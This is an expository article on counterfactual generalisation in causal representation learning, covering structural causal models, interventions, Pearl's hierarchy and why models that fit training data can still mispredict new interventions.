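# Counterfactual generalisation in causal representation learning

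## What are interventions, counterfactuals and learned causal variables?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with finding causal variables in raw data. For example, a system given the pixels from a camera has to recover the objects that push, heat or hide one another, and the relations between them. One goal is counterfactual generalisation, the ability of a trained model to predict what would happen under interventions absent from its training data, including ones that would never occur in nature.

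Causal representation learning takes most of its vocabulary from causal inference, an older field that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to shape. Several of the terms have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary speech.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, discuss a case with only two variables, the altitude of a weather station (A) and its average annual temperature (T). Altitude affects temperature, and temperature does not affect altitude. As a model, that comes to two lines:

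A := U

T := f(A, V)

The noise term U stands for whatever leads people to build stations where they do. V stands for everything besides altitude that makes one station warmer than another, such as a sheltered valley or a nearby lake. The function f is deterministic, so any randomness in the temperatures comes from U and V. Researchers usually assume that the noise terms are independent. If latitude influenced both the altitude at which people build and the temperature they record, leaving it out of the model would make U and V correlated, and latitude would be a hidden common cause.

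In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress that a structural equation is an assignment, written ":=". The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and the two cannot be swapped. With an ordinary equation, one can often solve for A given T. But heating the air around a weather station raises the temperature T without lowering the station's altitude A.

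### Hard and soft interventions

An intervention is a change to one or more of the equations. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value. If someone carries the thermometer up to 3,000 metres, the first line of the model becomes A := 3,000 and the second line stays the same. Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = 3,000). The distribution of all the variables after the change is the interventional distribution, and the resulting distribution of temperature alone is P(T | do(A = 3,000)).

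A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism without fixing the variable's value. For example, a warmer climate might add two degrees at every altitude, so that T := f(A, V) + 2. Temperature still depends on altitude. Many authors call hard interventions "perfect" and soft ones "imperfect", but their definitions differ. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of the field, uses "imperfect" only when the new mechanism keeps the variable's original causes, while Schölkopf and colleagues use it for any change to the function or the noise term.

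Both kinds of intervention leave the other equations unchanged. This is an assumption about the world, and the weather stations show why it is often reasonable. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so the overall pattern of altitudes and temperatures differs. But altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both countries, because the physics is the same.

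Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that it has that value. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, make the point with a dice game. Somebody rolls two dice and reports only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. If the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is certainly zero:

P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1

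Now suppose that the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This is the hard intervention do(X := 2). It replaces the equation for the sum and has no effect on the dice, which still match in one roll out of six:

P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6

In the first case we throw away every roll except the double one. In the second we keep every roll and overwrite one number.

### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce. For the sum of two dice, the support runs from 2 to 12, and 13 lies outside it.

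With two variables, the support can be drawn on a grid, with the eleven possible sums along the bottom and the eleven possible differences up the side. A dot marks each pair that some roll of the dice can produce. The 36 dots form a diamond on the grid of 121 squares. A sum of 2 and a difference of 3 each occur in the ordinary game, but never together, so that pair has no dot and is outside the support.

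But when the cheating reporter applies do(X := 2), a reported sum of 2 can appear with any difference from −5 to 5, which fills a whole column of the graph paper with dots. So an intervention can produce combinations that would never appear in data from the undisturbed game, even when it sets a variable to a familiar value.

### Pearl's hierarchy

Pearl's hierarchy sorts causal questions into three levels: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate all three with a medical example. An associational question is how likely heart failure is given a patient's blood pressure and other measurements, and it concerns only which things occur together. An interventional question is whether that probability would change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise regularly. A counterfactual question is whether this patient, who has already suffered heart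 failure, would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two by time: interventional questions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern something that has already happened.

These questions can have very different answers in the same population. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with a symptom that only resistant patients have.

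At the associational level, the drug looks excellent, since about 74% of the patients who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. At the interventional level, it looks bad. If a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official gave it to nobody. The patients who took the drug did better because doctors had been giving it mainly to people it could help. A counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. The answer is about 2%.

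The levels form a hierarchy because a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it but not, in general, those above it. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Past sales data are not enough, since customers may behave differently under the new price. To infer the effects of an intervention from observations, the shop also needs causal assumptions, such as assumptions about which variables affect which.

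### Computing a unit-level counterfactual

A unit-level counterfactual is what would have happened to one observed case if an intervention had been made and the case's noise terms had stayed the same. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) lists the three steps for computing it from the structural equations under their standard names of abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the equation is Y := 2X + U, and we observe a case with X = 1 and Y = 3. To find what Y would have been if X had been 4, we infer from the observation that U = 1 (abduction), set X to 4 (action), and compute Y = 2·4 + 1 = 9 (prediction).

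1. Infer the noise (abduction). Since 3 = 2 × 1 + U, the noise term for this case is U = 1.
2. Change the equation (action). Replace whatever determined X with X := 4.
3. Recompute (prediction). With the same noise term, Y = 2 × 4 + 1 = 9.

For the interventional question, we know nothing about the individual case. If U follows a standard normal distribution, do(X := 4) gives Y a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The counterfactual answer is exactly 9, because we know from the observation that this case is one unit above the average.

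The noise cannot always be recovered exactly. In the drug example, the records do not show whether a patient who died untreated was resistant, so abduction gives only a probability. About 2% of the untreated patients who died were resistant, and since the drug saves only resistant patients, the same 2% would have survived with it, which is the figure given earlier.

Abduction also requires the equations themselves, which interventional distributions do not determine. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that many different combinations of functions and noise terms represent the same conditional distribution. For example, a second model could keep Y := 2X + U when X is below 2 but use Y := 2X − U when X is 2 or more. Because the normal distribution of U is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of U leaves every interventional distribution unchanged, so no experiment could distinguish the two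 models. But for our observed case, the second model gives 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 instead of 9.

Some statisticians and philosophers distrust unit-level counterfactuals, partly because nobody can rerun the same case with a different value of X. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some critics regard such claims as unscientific for this reason. The objection is much weaker against counterfactual generalisation, which despite its name concerns interventional distributions. Researchers can test its predictions by carrying out the intervention enough times, in the world or in a simulator.

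### Learning causal variables from raw data

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody has already chosen and measured the variables, such as the altitude and temperature of each weather station. When the data are photographs, we observe only pixels. Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models* that the variables, graph and parameters of the structural causal model are then all unobserved.

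Pixels are poorly suited to being causal variables. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of a picture of a hand and a cube, in which one finger moves and the cube falls. In terms of objects, this is a small change in the position of the finger and, as a result, of the cube, but it changes many pixel values at once. A shift of the camera or the lighting may change all of them. Pixels also do not act on one another, so painting over the finger in the photograph will not make the cube fall. And a pixel that belongs to the cube in one photograph may belong to the table in the next, so an intervention on that pixel has no stable meaning.

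The standard set-up therefore has two layers. There are a few latent causal variables, z, which nobody measures directly and which obey a structural causal model of their own. There is also a mixing function, g, which turns them into the raw data:

x = g(z)

For photographs, z might hold the positions of the finger, the cube and the lamp, while x holds thousands of pixel values and g describes how optics and the camera turn z into x. Neither z nor g is known. Theorists usually assume that g never maps two different values of z to the same image. This assumption can fail when a box completely hides a ball, because the ball could be in different places behind the box without changing the image.

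An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers train to undo g. It takes an image and returns an estimate of z. They often train it together with a decoder, which turns the estimate back into an image, and adjust both until the rebuilt images match the originals. Causal versions add structural equations between the latent variables. *FlexCausal* (2026), for example, assigns each causal variable a block of several numbers and defines a structural causal model over the blocks.

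Structural equations distinguish causal representation learning from older work on "disentangled" representations. Much of that work looked for factors that vary independently, but causal variables are often statistically dependent. Schölkopf and colleagues note that forks and knives tend to appear on the same tables, yet a useful representation would still keep them separate. The best level of detail depends on which interventions matter for the task. For example, a hand could be represented as one variable or as five separate fingers.

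*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a small success that illustrates the goal. Its experiment uses simple images of balls and a seesaw, each reduced to 256 pixels that are either bright or dark. Four yes-or-no variables generate the images, including whether a ball is present on a tray and whether a hidden ball has come into view. Two of the variables influence a third, which influences the fourth. The method recovered this graph exactly from the pixels alone, though the experiment's designers already knew the correct graph because they had built it into the images.

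Real photographs come without the true values of the causal variables, and accurate reconstructions do not prove that a model has learned them. An encoder could return two numbers, each a different mixture of the finger's position and the cube's, and a suitable decoder would still reconstruct the images perfectly. A quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine it, up to a stated ambiguity. For latent causal variables, researchers usually accept that the learned variables may differ from the true ones in order and scale, provided that each corresponds to exactly one true variable. Observational images do not guarantee even this without further assumptions, so Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, train on pairs of images from before and after an intervention.

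## What does counterfactual generalisation ask a model to do?

Finding the true causal variables is mostly a way to help models generalise to data unlike their training data. Machine-learning models do not do this reliably, and *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) presents this shortcoming as the main motivation for causal representation learning. In counterfactual generalisation, the unfamiliar data come from an intervention absent from the training data.

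### The task

A laboratory might switch off several genes in a type of cell, mostly one at a time, record how the cells grow, and then want to predict the effect of a new combination. With 20 genes, each either on or off, there are over a million combinations, so testing them all is impractical. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) uses gene knockouts like these to introduce a general statement of the task.

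In their notation, σ lists what the experimenter did to each part of the system, with 0 meaning "left alone". For three genes, σ = (1, 1, 0) means the experimenter switched off the first two. Each σ has its own distribution of measurements, p(x; σ). The model receives a dataset for every σ in a training set, Σ_train, and has to predict p(x; σ*) for any σ* outside that set. Researchers often also want the average of some outcome, such as growth. Data from undisturbed cells are the dataset for σ = (0, 0, 0), and in some studies they are the only data available.

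The model also needs a description of the new intervention. For a new combination of knockouts, σ* is enough, provided that each gene was switched off somewhere in the training data. A new drug is harder, because the label "drug 17" contains no information about what the drug does. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (Schneider, Lorch and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each drug by its known features and trains a model to infer which mechanisms a drug with those features would change. Researchers usually also supply causal assumptions, such as which interventions act directly on which variables, because the data alone rarely determine the answer.

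The simplest measure of error compares averages. If the model predicts an average growth of 50 after a double knockout and the laboratory measures 70, the model is off by 20. But a model can get the average right and the distribution wrong. For example, it might predict that every cell will grow at half speed when half the cells actually die and the other half grow normally. Detecting this error requires a measure of distance between the whole predicted distribution and the measured one. The choice of interventions to score also matters, because an average over a thousand easy ones can hide a large error on the one that somebody cares about.

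### The 2021 programme

Schölkopf and colleagues note that "generalisation" can mean going from one data point to the next within the same distribution, or going from one problem to another, which is much harder. They want causal models for the harder kind. In their view, knowledge of causal relations should hold outside the support of the training data and extend to purely hypothetical situations. They compare this to the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's idea of thinking as acting in an imagined space.

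A table in their paper, which they adapted from an earlier textbook, compares four kinds of model. Its main columns are these:

| Kind of model | Predicts new samples from the same distribution | Predicts under interventions | Answers counterfactual questions | Can be learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (usually differential equations) | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Structural causal model | yes | yes | yes | ? |
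| Causal graphical model | yes | yes | no | ? |
| Statistical model | yes | no | no | yes |

In the example given for the bottom row, the number of storks in a European country predicts its human birth rate fairly well. A statistical model can use this pattern, but it would wrongly predict more babies if somebody released a thousand storks.

A causal graphical model records which variables affect which, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes, but not the functions or noise terms. That is enough to work out an interventional distribution but not to replay one patient's case with the same noise, which is why the third row has a "no". A correct causal graphical model would therefore be enough for counterfactual generalisation.

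The table describes what each kind of model can do if it is correct. A structural causal model with an arrow pointing the wrong way will give wrong answers about interventions. The question marks in the last column are about whether anyone can learn a correct model from data. The table is therefore a good reason to want causal models, but it is not evidence that we can learn them from pixels.

The "no" for statistical models applies most clearly to models trained on undisturbed data. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues accept that a model could in principle learn a direct mapping from experimental conditions to outcomes if it were trained on a sufficient variety of experiments, but they object that laboratories rarely have enough variety.

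### An unsettled name

"Counterfactual generalisation" has no agreed definition, and researchers working on the task often call it something else. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use "intervention generalization", while *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* uses "intervention extrapolation". In *Causal inference and generalization* (2021), a blog post responding to the 2021 programme, a statistician prefers "causal generalization". The statistician recommends hierarchical models, which share information between related groups, and considers the problems important whatever they are called.

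Most of the confusion comes from the word "counterfactual", which usually refers to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, whereas an interventional distribution belongs to the second.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, makes the same distinction for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. A conventional world model gives a separate distribution of outcomes for each action, while a counterfactual one gives the joint distribution of the outcomes of all the candidate actions in the same physical situation. If a robot pushes a box and it slides ten centimetres, a counterfactual model can use that result to predict how far the same box would have slid after a harder push.

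Some questions fall between interventional and counterfactual. Schölkopf and colleagues point out in a footnote that both kinds have the form P(A | B, do(C)), where B is what one already knows about the case. The question is an ordinary interventional one if B is empty and a counterfactual one if B contains all the noise terms. It would fall between the two if one knew only that the box is made of cardboard.

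Many statisticians use "counterfactual" for second-level quantities. In *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026), the "counterfactual distribution" is the distribution of outcomes if the whole population received a given treatment, which Pearl would call interventional. The paper distinguishes this from unit-level counterfactuals, which require untestable assumptions about how one person's outcomes under different treatments relate.

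In this tradition, the treatment is often not new. *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) compares a "factual" distribution, in which patients receive the treatments they actually got, with a "counterfactual" one, in which the same patients receive the opposite treatments. Both treatments appear in the training data. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) goes further and imposes a condition on the support, without which its counterfactual distribution is not well defined. This condition is sensible for a medical statistician, but it excludes much of what makes counterfactual generalisation interesting.

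Machine learning papers also use "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) describes "counterfactuality" as including alternative histories, but then gives a formula for an interventional distribution. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* defines counterfactuals as questions about single units, but also uses the word for simulated tumours under interventions outside the support of the training data.

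*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies a different requirement, that a model's output should stay the same when an irrelevant part of its input changes. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a film review should not affect a model's estimate of whether the reviewer liked the film. A model can pass this test by ignoring gender, even if it cannot predict the effect of any intervention.

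The difference between the levels is worth preserving because each step up the hierarchy requires stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly, so the more powerful tools apply to fewer situations (Beretta, 2026, *Towards Realistic Models of Change*).

### From new samples to sharks on land

Some new interventions are much further from the training data than others. Besserve (2024), in *A causal perspective on reliable and interpretable representation learning*, uses pictures of marine animals to illustrate the kinds of change one can make. In his model, the background of a picture affects which animal appears in it, and the background and the animal together produce the image:

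background := U

animal := f

image := g

In the mildest case, a model must handle new samples from the same process that produced its training data. For example, a model trained on photographs of stingrays over sand must handle a photograph of another stingray over another patch of sand. This is ordinary machine learning and involves no new intervention.

New combinations of seen interventions are harder to predict. The laboratory has switched off gene 1 in some cells and gene 2 in others, and the model has to predict what happens when both are off. The data cover each change separately, but the two changes may interact. If the two genes do the same job, the cell may survive losing one of them but die if it loses both.

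The next task is to predict at values outside the support of the training data. Suppose every weather station in the training data lies between 200 and 2,000 metres, and the model has to predict the temperature at 3,000 metres. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes extrapolation as generalising beyond the support of the training distribution, or beyond the support's convex hull, which also includes everything between the observed values. If no station lies between 900 and 1,100 metres, then 1,000 metres is outside the support but inside the hull. Predicting within a gap like this is usually safer than predicting above the highest station or below the lowest.

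Their example is fluorescent hair, which is very rare or absent in a standard collection of celebrity photographs. They took a trained image generator, found the parts of its last hidden layer that controlled hair, and changed how those parts fed into the red, green and blue channels of the image. The faces came out with fluorescent hair but the same haircuts. The result was far from the data but still realistic, since some people do dye their hair these colours.

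The most demanding interventions are those that never occur in nature. Besserve's hard intervention is "only sharks, everywhere". It replaces the second equation with animal := shark and leaves the backgrounds alone, so a field now has a shark in it. The training data may include both sharks and fields, but no real photograph shows them together. *Counterfactual generative networks* makes unnatural combinations on purpose, using a system that generates an object's shape, texture and background separately and can therefore mix them freely.

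Besserve also describes a soft intervention, "only sharks when in the sea", which changes the second equation only for sea backgrounds. Every picture it produces could be a real photograph, but the proportions are odd because sea backgrounds now appear only with sharks.

His counterfactual, "had it been a shark instead of a stingray", starts from one picture and keeps its background. It ranks above "only sharks, everywhere" in Pearl's hierarchy, but the result may be an ordinary picture of a shark in the sea. The level of a causal question is therefore separate from how strange the intervention is, and a model could be good at answering higher-level questions but bad at handling strange interventions, or the reverse.

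The ordering above measures distance from the training data, but how much that distance adds to the difficulty depends on the mechanisms. A physicist can predict the path of a cannonball on an imaginary planet because the laws of motion are simple and she knows them, but she may have no idea what happens to a cell after two routine gene knockouts.

### Unseen, unrealistic and incoherent interventions

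An unseen intervention is one with no examples in the training data. This depends only on the dataset, so collecting more data can change it. An unrealistic intervention produces cases that the natural process never or almost never produces. Collecting more natural data will not help to get examples of these cases, though a simulator or a photo editor might.

Whether a change is unseen doesn't determine whether it is realistic. Moving a weather station to a height missing from the records is an unseen but realistic change. If somebody adds ten thousand edited pictures of sharks in fields to the training set, "only sharks, everywhere" is no longer unseen, but it is just as unrealistic as before.

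An incoherent intervention contradicts the definitions of the variables. In the dice game from the previous section, if X is the actual sum, nobody can set X to 2 while the dice show a three and a four, because their sum is 7 by definition. No experiment or simulator could carry out this intervention, so any output a model returns is an answer to a different question. Setting the reported sum to 2 is coherent, because the player can say any number whatever the dice show.

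A milder version of the problem, which is easy to miss, arises with "set the actual sum to 7". The dice can be turned to add up to 7 in six ways, which give differences of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Until somebody specifies how to turn the dice, the intervention has no single interventional distribution. Learned variables make this worse, because a neural network may well produce one variable that is partly a function of another, and there are no written definitions to reveal it.

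It can also be hard to tell whether an unrealistic result is a real extrapolation or a malfunction. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) intervened on the internal variables of trained image generators. They call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced the resulting images. An unfaithful intervention may yield a real extrapolation, such as a familiar object against a background it never had in training, or it may yield an artefact. For example, forcing a neuron to a very large value can saturate the neurons after it, and the strange image that results then reflects a malfunction of the network.

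### Neighbouring tasks

Counterfactual generalisation requires a model to predict what pictures will be like after a change, given a description of that change. In domain generalisation, by contrast, a model trained on data from several settings receives data from a new one and only has to make good predictions about it. For example, a shark detector trained on pictures of five reefs might have to label pictures from a sixth, which it may manage by ignoring the background.

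The tasks are closest when a known intervention causes the change of setting. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives the example of predicting patients' outcomes if only 10% of people had access to a treatment. It relates this kind of prediction to domain adaptation and out-of-distribution generalisation.

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. A model that has learned from red vans and blue sports cars may have to recognise or draw a blue van. This overlaps with predicting the effects of new combinations of interventions, but it need not involve predicting effects at all. A compositional model asked for a picture of a station at 3,000 metres on a 25 °C day should combine that altitude and temperature. But if the user says that somebody has carried the thermometer up to 3,000 metres, a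 causal model should work out that its reading will fall.

Transportability concerns whether an experimental result from one population applies to another. Suppose a drug trial succeeded in Switzerland, and doctors want to know how well the drug would work in Austria, where the patients are older. The population is new but the intervention is familiar, whereas counterfactual generalisation usually involves a new intervention in the same population.

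### What counts as the right answer?

The most convincing test is to hold out some experiments. For example, a laboratory trains the model on single knockouts, records its prediction for a double knockout, and then does the double knockout to check the prediction. This works only for interventions that someone can carry out and afford. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use a laboratory as their motivating example, but even they tested their method on semi-synthetic experiments, which combine real data with simulation.

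*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to illustrate a less obvious weakness of held-out experiments. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. Eventually he does something that leaves the distribution of A unchanged, and she declares her prediction right.

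Sofia would have won this argument even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people decide which actions count as interventions as she does, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data will pass every experimental test. Deciding beforehand which real action corresponds to which intervention in the model avoids this problem. Laboratory protocols often do this. It is much harder for a variable that a neural network has found in a set of photographs, since no protocol exists for changing it.

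With a simulator, researchers can carry out interventions that are impossible in the world and rerun a single case with the same hidden conditions. *CoPhy* (2019) applies this to simple physical scenes. A model observes how one scene began and ended, then has to predict the end of a second version with a different beginning. The outcome depends on properties that a single image does not reveal, so the first ending provides evidence about them. Models that used this evidence outperformed conventional forecasting.

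*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a test whose interventions differ explicitly from those used in training, including altered actions, changed objects and delayed effects. Under this proposal, the case for building in causal structure would be overstated if ordinary predictive models did as well as causal models on the unfamiliar interventions with the same computing power.

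A simulator's answers are only as good as its equations, and for unrealistic interventions somebody has to choose the equations. A graphics program can put a shark in a field, but whether the shark swims through the air or lies on the grass depends on what the programmer decided to keep the same. Either picture can be correct, depending on that choice, so a fair test has to make the choice clear to the model.

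Another option is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives several such measures from the axioms that all counterfactuals obey. One axiom is that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so a model told to replace a shark with a shark should return the same picture. Failing such a check is a bad sign, but passing is weak evidence that the model's answers are correct, because every structural causal model satisfies the axioms, including the two in the previous section that gave 9 and 7 for the same case.

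The remaining option is human judgement, which is easy to get for any picture. But people mostly judge whether a picture looks plausible, and the correct result of an unrealistic intervention may look absurd. Image classifiers don't offer an independent standard either. Besserve shows a hybrid picture made by copying part of one image's internal representation into another's. Of four well-known classifiers, two labelled it a koala and two a teddy bear.

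## Why can a model that fits its training data still get new interventions wrong?

Different causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still predict different results for a new intervention, so a good fit does not show which model is right. More data of the same kind will not help, because these models would fit it equally well. In each of the three small examples below, two models fit an unlimited amount of data exactly.

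### Same observations, different effects

Suppose X is the number of police officers in a district and Y is the number of crimes on record, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Perhaps more officers record more crimes:

X := W

Y := 0.6X + 0.8U

Or perhaps crime attracts officers:

Y := W

X := 0.6Y + 0.8V

The noise terms U, V and W are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. If officers record crimes, the variance of Y is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and its correlation with X is 0.6. The other model is the same with X and Y swapped, so it has the same variances and correlation. The means, variances and correlation fully determine a normal distribution of two variables, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. In both, districts with X = 2 have an average Y of 1.2.

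Suppose the city hires enough officers to set X to 2 in every district. If officers record crimes, the mean of Y rises to 1.2. If crime attracts officers, the intervention replaces only the equation for X, so the mean of Y stays at 0.

A neural network trained to predict Y from X would learn the formula 0.6X in either case, with an average squared error of 0.64, the lowest possible. It would do just as well on districts it had never seen. But if the city hired more officers, the formula would predict the result correctly in only one of the two cases.

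The example depends on the normal distribution. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) points out that observations alone determine the whole model if the relations are linear and the noise terms are independent and not normal. With uniform noise, for example, the scatter plot is a parallelogram. Its left and right sides are vertical if X causes Y, and its top and bottom are horizontal if Y causes X. But the analyst has to assume that the relation is linear and that no hidden common cause affects both variables.

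### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

The city could also settle the matter by assigning officers at random. But even every possible experiment on the measured variables would leave some questions unanswered.

Suppose a fair coin X decides whether a patient gets a drug, and Y records whether the patient recovers, with 1 meaning yes in both cases. A second fair coin, U, stands for an unmeasured trait of the patient. In one model, Y := U, the drug does nothing. In another, Y := X xor U, Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so patients with U = 0 recover only with the drug and patients with U = 1 recover only without it.

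In a trial, half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it, whichever model is true. No other possible intervention can distinguish the models either. But the models differ on what the drug would have done for a patient who went without it and did not recover (X = 0, Y = 0). Both imply that U = 0 for this patient, so the drug would have made no difference if Y := U, but would have cured the patient if Y := X xor U.

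The models disagree about a unit-level counterfactual, and counterfactual generalisation only concerns interventional distributions. But the disagreement affects interventional predictions too if someone invents a blood test for U and gives the drug only to patients with U = 0. This is a soft intervention on X, since treatment now depends on U. Half the patients will recover if the drug does nothing, and all of them will recover under the xor model, yet the original trial is equally consistent with both predictions.

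### Same function, up to the edge of the data

Now suppose we know that X causes Y, there is no noise, and an experimenter can set X to any value from −1 to 1. Two functions fit all the results:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + max(0, |x| − 1)²

When |x| is at most 1, the extra term is zero and the functions agree. At x = 3, the extra term is (3 − 1)² = 4, so f gives 3 and g gives 7. Their behaviour at the edge of the data gives no sign of this difference, since they have the same slope at x = 1 and still differ by only 0.01 at x = 1.1.

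In this example, the causal graph is correct and the experiments are flawless, but the model's prediction for do(X = 3) is still a guess because 3 is outside the support of the training data. The same problem arises with the weather stations from the earlier sections. We can know that altitude affects temperature without knowing how quickly the air cools above the highest station.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

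Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that such examples are the normal case for the gaps between the levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

The theorem uses the idea of a collapse. For a true model M*, the interventional level collapses to the associational level if every model with the same observational distribution as M* also has the same interventional distributions. Someone who knew the observational distribution could then, in principle, work out everything about interventions. Collapse of the counterfactual level to the interventional level is defined in the same way. According to the theorem, a higher level almost never collapses to a lower one.

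In the formal version that *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates, "almost never" means that the models for which a collapse happens have Lebesgue measure zero within the space of all models. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. These models are like the points on a line drawn on a sheet of paper. There are infinitely many of them, but the line has zero area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

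So "almost always" describes how many models have the problem. Many questions may still be answerable, because a single disagreement about a single intervention is enough to prevent a collapse, and the errors may be small. Real systems are also not chosen at random. If physics or biology makes models on the line more likely, the line's lack of area is little reason for pessimism.

Ibeling and Icard prove a topological version that does not depend on a measure. Without assumptions, observations never, not just almost never, determine all the interventional distributions, because a hidden common cause can always imitate or mask an effect. Interventional distributions can sometimes determine all the counterfactual ones, for instance in a fully deterministic model, which has no noise. But Ibeling and Icard show that the cases where this happens form a "meager" set, meaning that it is small in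 a topological sense, roughly like something full of holes.

This version has an advantage because topology has a known connection to statistical testing. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit and, whenever it is true, accepts it with near certainty as the data grow. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, and a meager set contains no open set except the empty one. So nobody can verify an assumption that would let us infer all counterfactuals from experiments, even with samples from every conceivable experiment. This holds even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

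In the model of the trial where the drug does nothing, half the patients always recover and half never do. We can move 1% of all patients from the first half into a group that the drug harms, and 1% from the second half into a group that it helps. The trial results stay the same because the harm and the help cancel. This works for any share up to 50%. At 50%, the result is the xor model. Ibeling and Icard illustrate their proof with an adjustment of this kind.

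The most common problem in counterfactual generalisation is to predict the effects of some interventions after seeing others. Neither version of the theorem directly covers this problem, but Ibeling and Icard include it among those that nobody can solve in general. The functions f and g are a simple case of it.

### Language models with the same test loss

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Researchers measure its success by its test loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in text held back from training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that a low test loss leaves much about the model undetermined.

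Their simplest case is an artificial language whose only sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Two rules describe it: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. No sentence in the language can start with "abaa", because that already breaks the second rule. A trained model given "abaa" as a prompt will still continue it. It might add two b's to make the numbers match, or it might add more a's.

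The prompt has probability zero in the test data, so how a model continues it cannot affect the test loss. Two models can both have the lowest possible loss and continue the prompt completely differently, just as f and g differ at x = 3.

Reizinger and colleagues show that the problem remains for real language models, even though they train on so much text that few prompts are strictly impossible. If a certain kind of prompt turns up once in a billion cases, a model could give the right continuation a probability of 10% when the true figure is 90%, and its average loss would rise by less than two billionths, which is too little to detect in a test loss.

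Reizinger and colleagues prove that a near-perfect fit to the training text does not guarantee in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had shown that, for training text from a certain family of random processes, a model that matched the text distribution perfectly would have this ability. Reizinger and colleagues construct distributions that are arbitrarily close to that text distribution, as measured by the loss, but lack the ability when prompts are sufficiently long.

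That paper is about unusual prompts, which are not interventions on the world. But someone may well ask a language model about an intervention that its training text rarely discusses, and two models with equal test loss can then give different answers.

### Predicting causes from effects

Another difficulty is that models often have to predict causes from their effects, such as the animal in front of a camera from the photograph, or a disease from the fever it produces. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) calls such tasks anti-causal and argues that most machine learning tasks are of this type.

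The trouble with going backwards is that the answer depends on more than one mechanism. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and that it causes a fever in 80% of them, while 10% of healthy people have a fever for other reasons. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with a fever has the disease is

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 47%.

Now a vaccination campaign reduces the share of people with the disease to 1%. The effect of the disease on the body has not changed, so a model that predicts fever from disease is as accurate as before. But the probability of disease given a fever falls to about 7%, and a diagnostic model that still gives 47% is badly wrong.

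An intervention on the symptom also makes the model's predictions wrong. Suppose the vaccination campaign has not happened, and a hospital gives every patient a drug that suppresses fever. In the old data, only about 2% of patients without a fever had the disease. Now nobody has a fever, so its absence carries no information, and the correct probability of disease for a patient without a fever is 10%.

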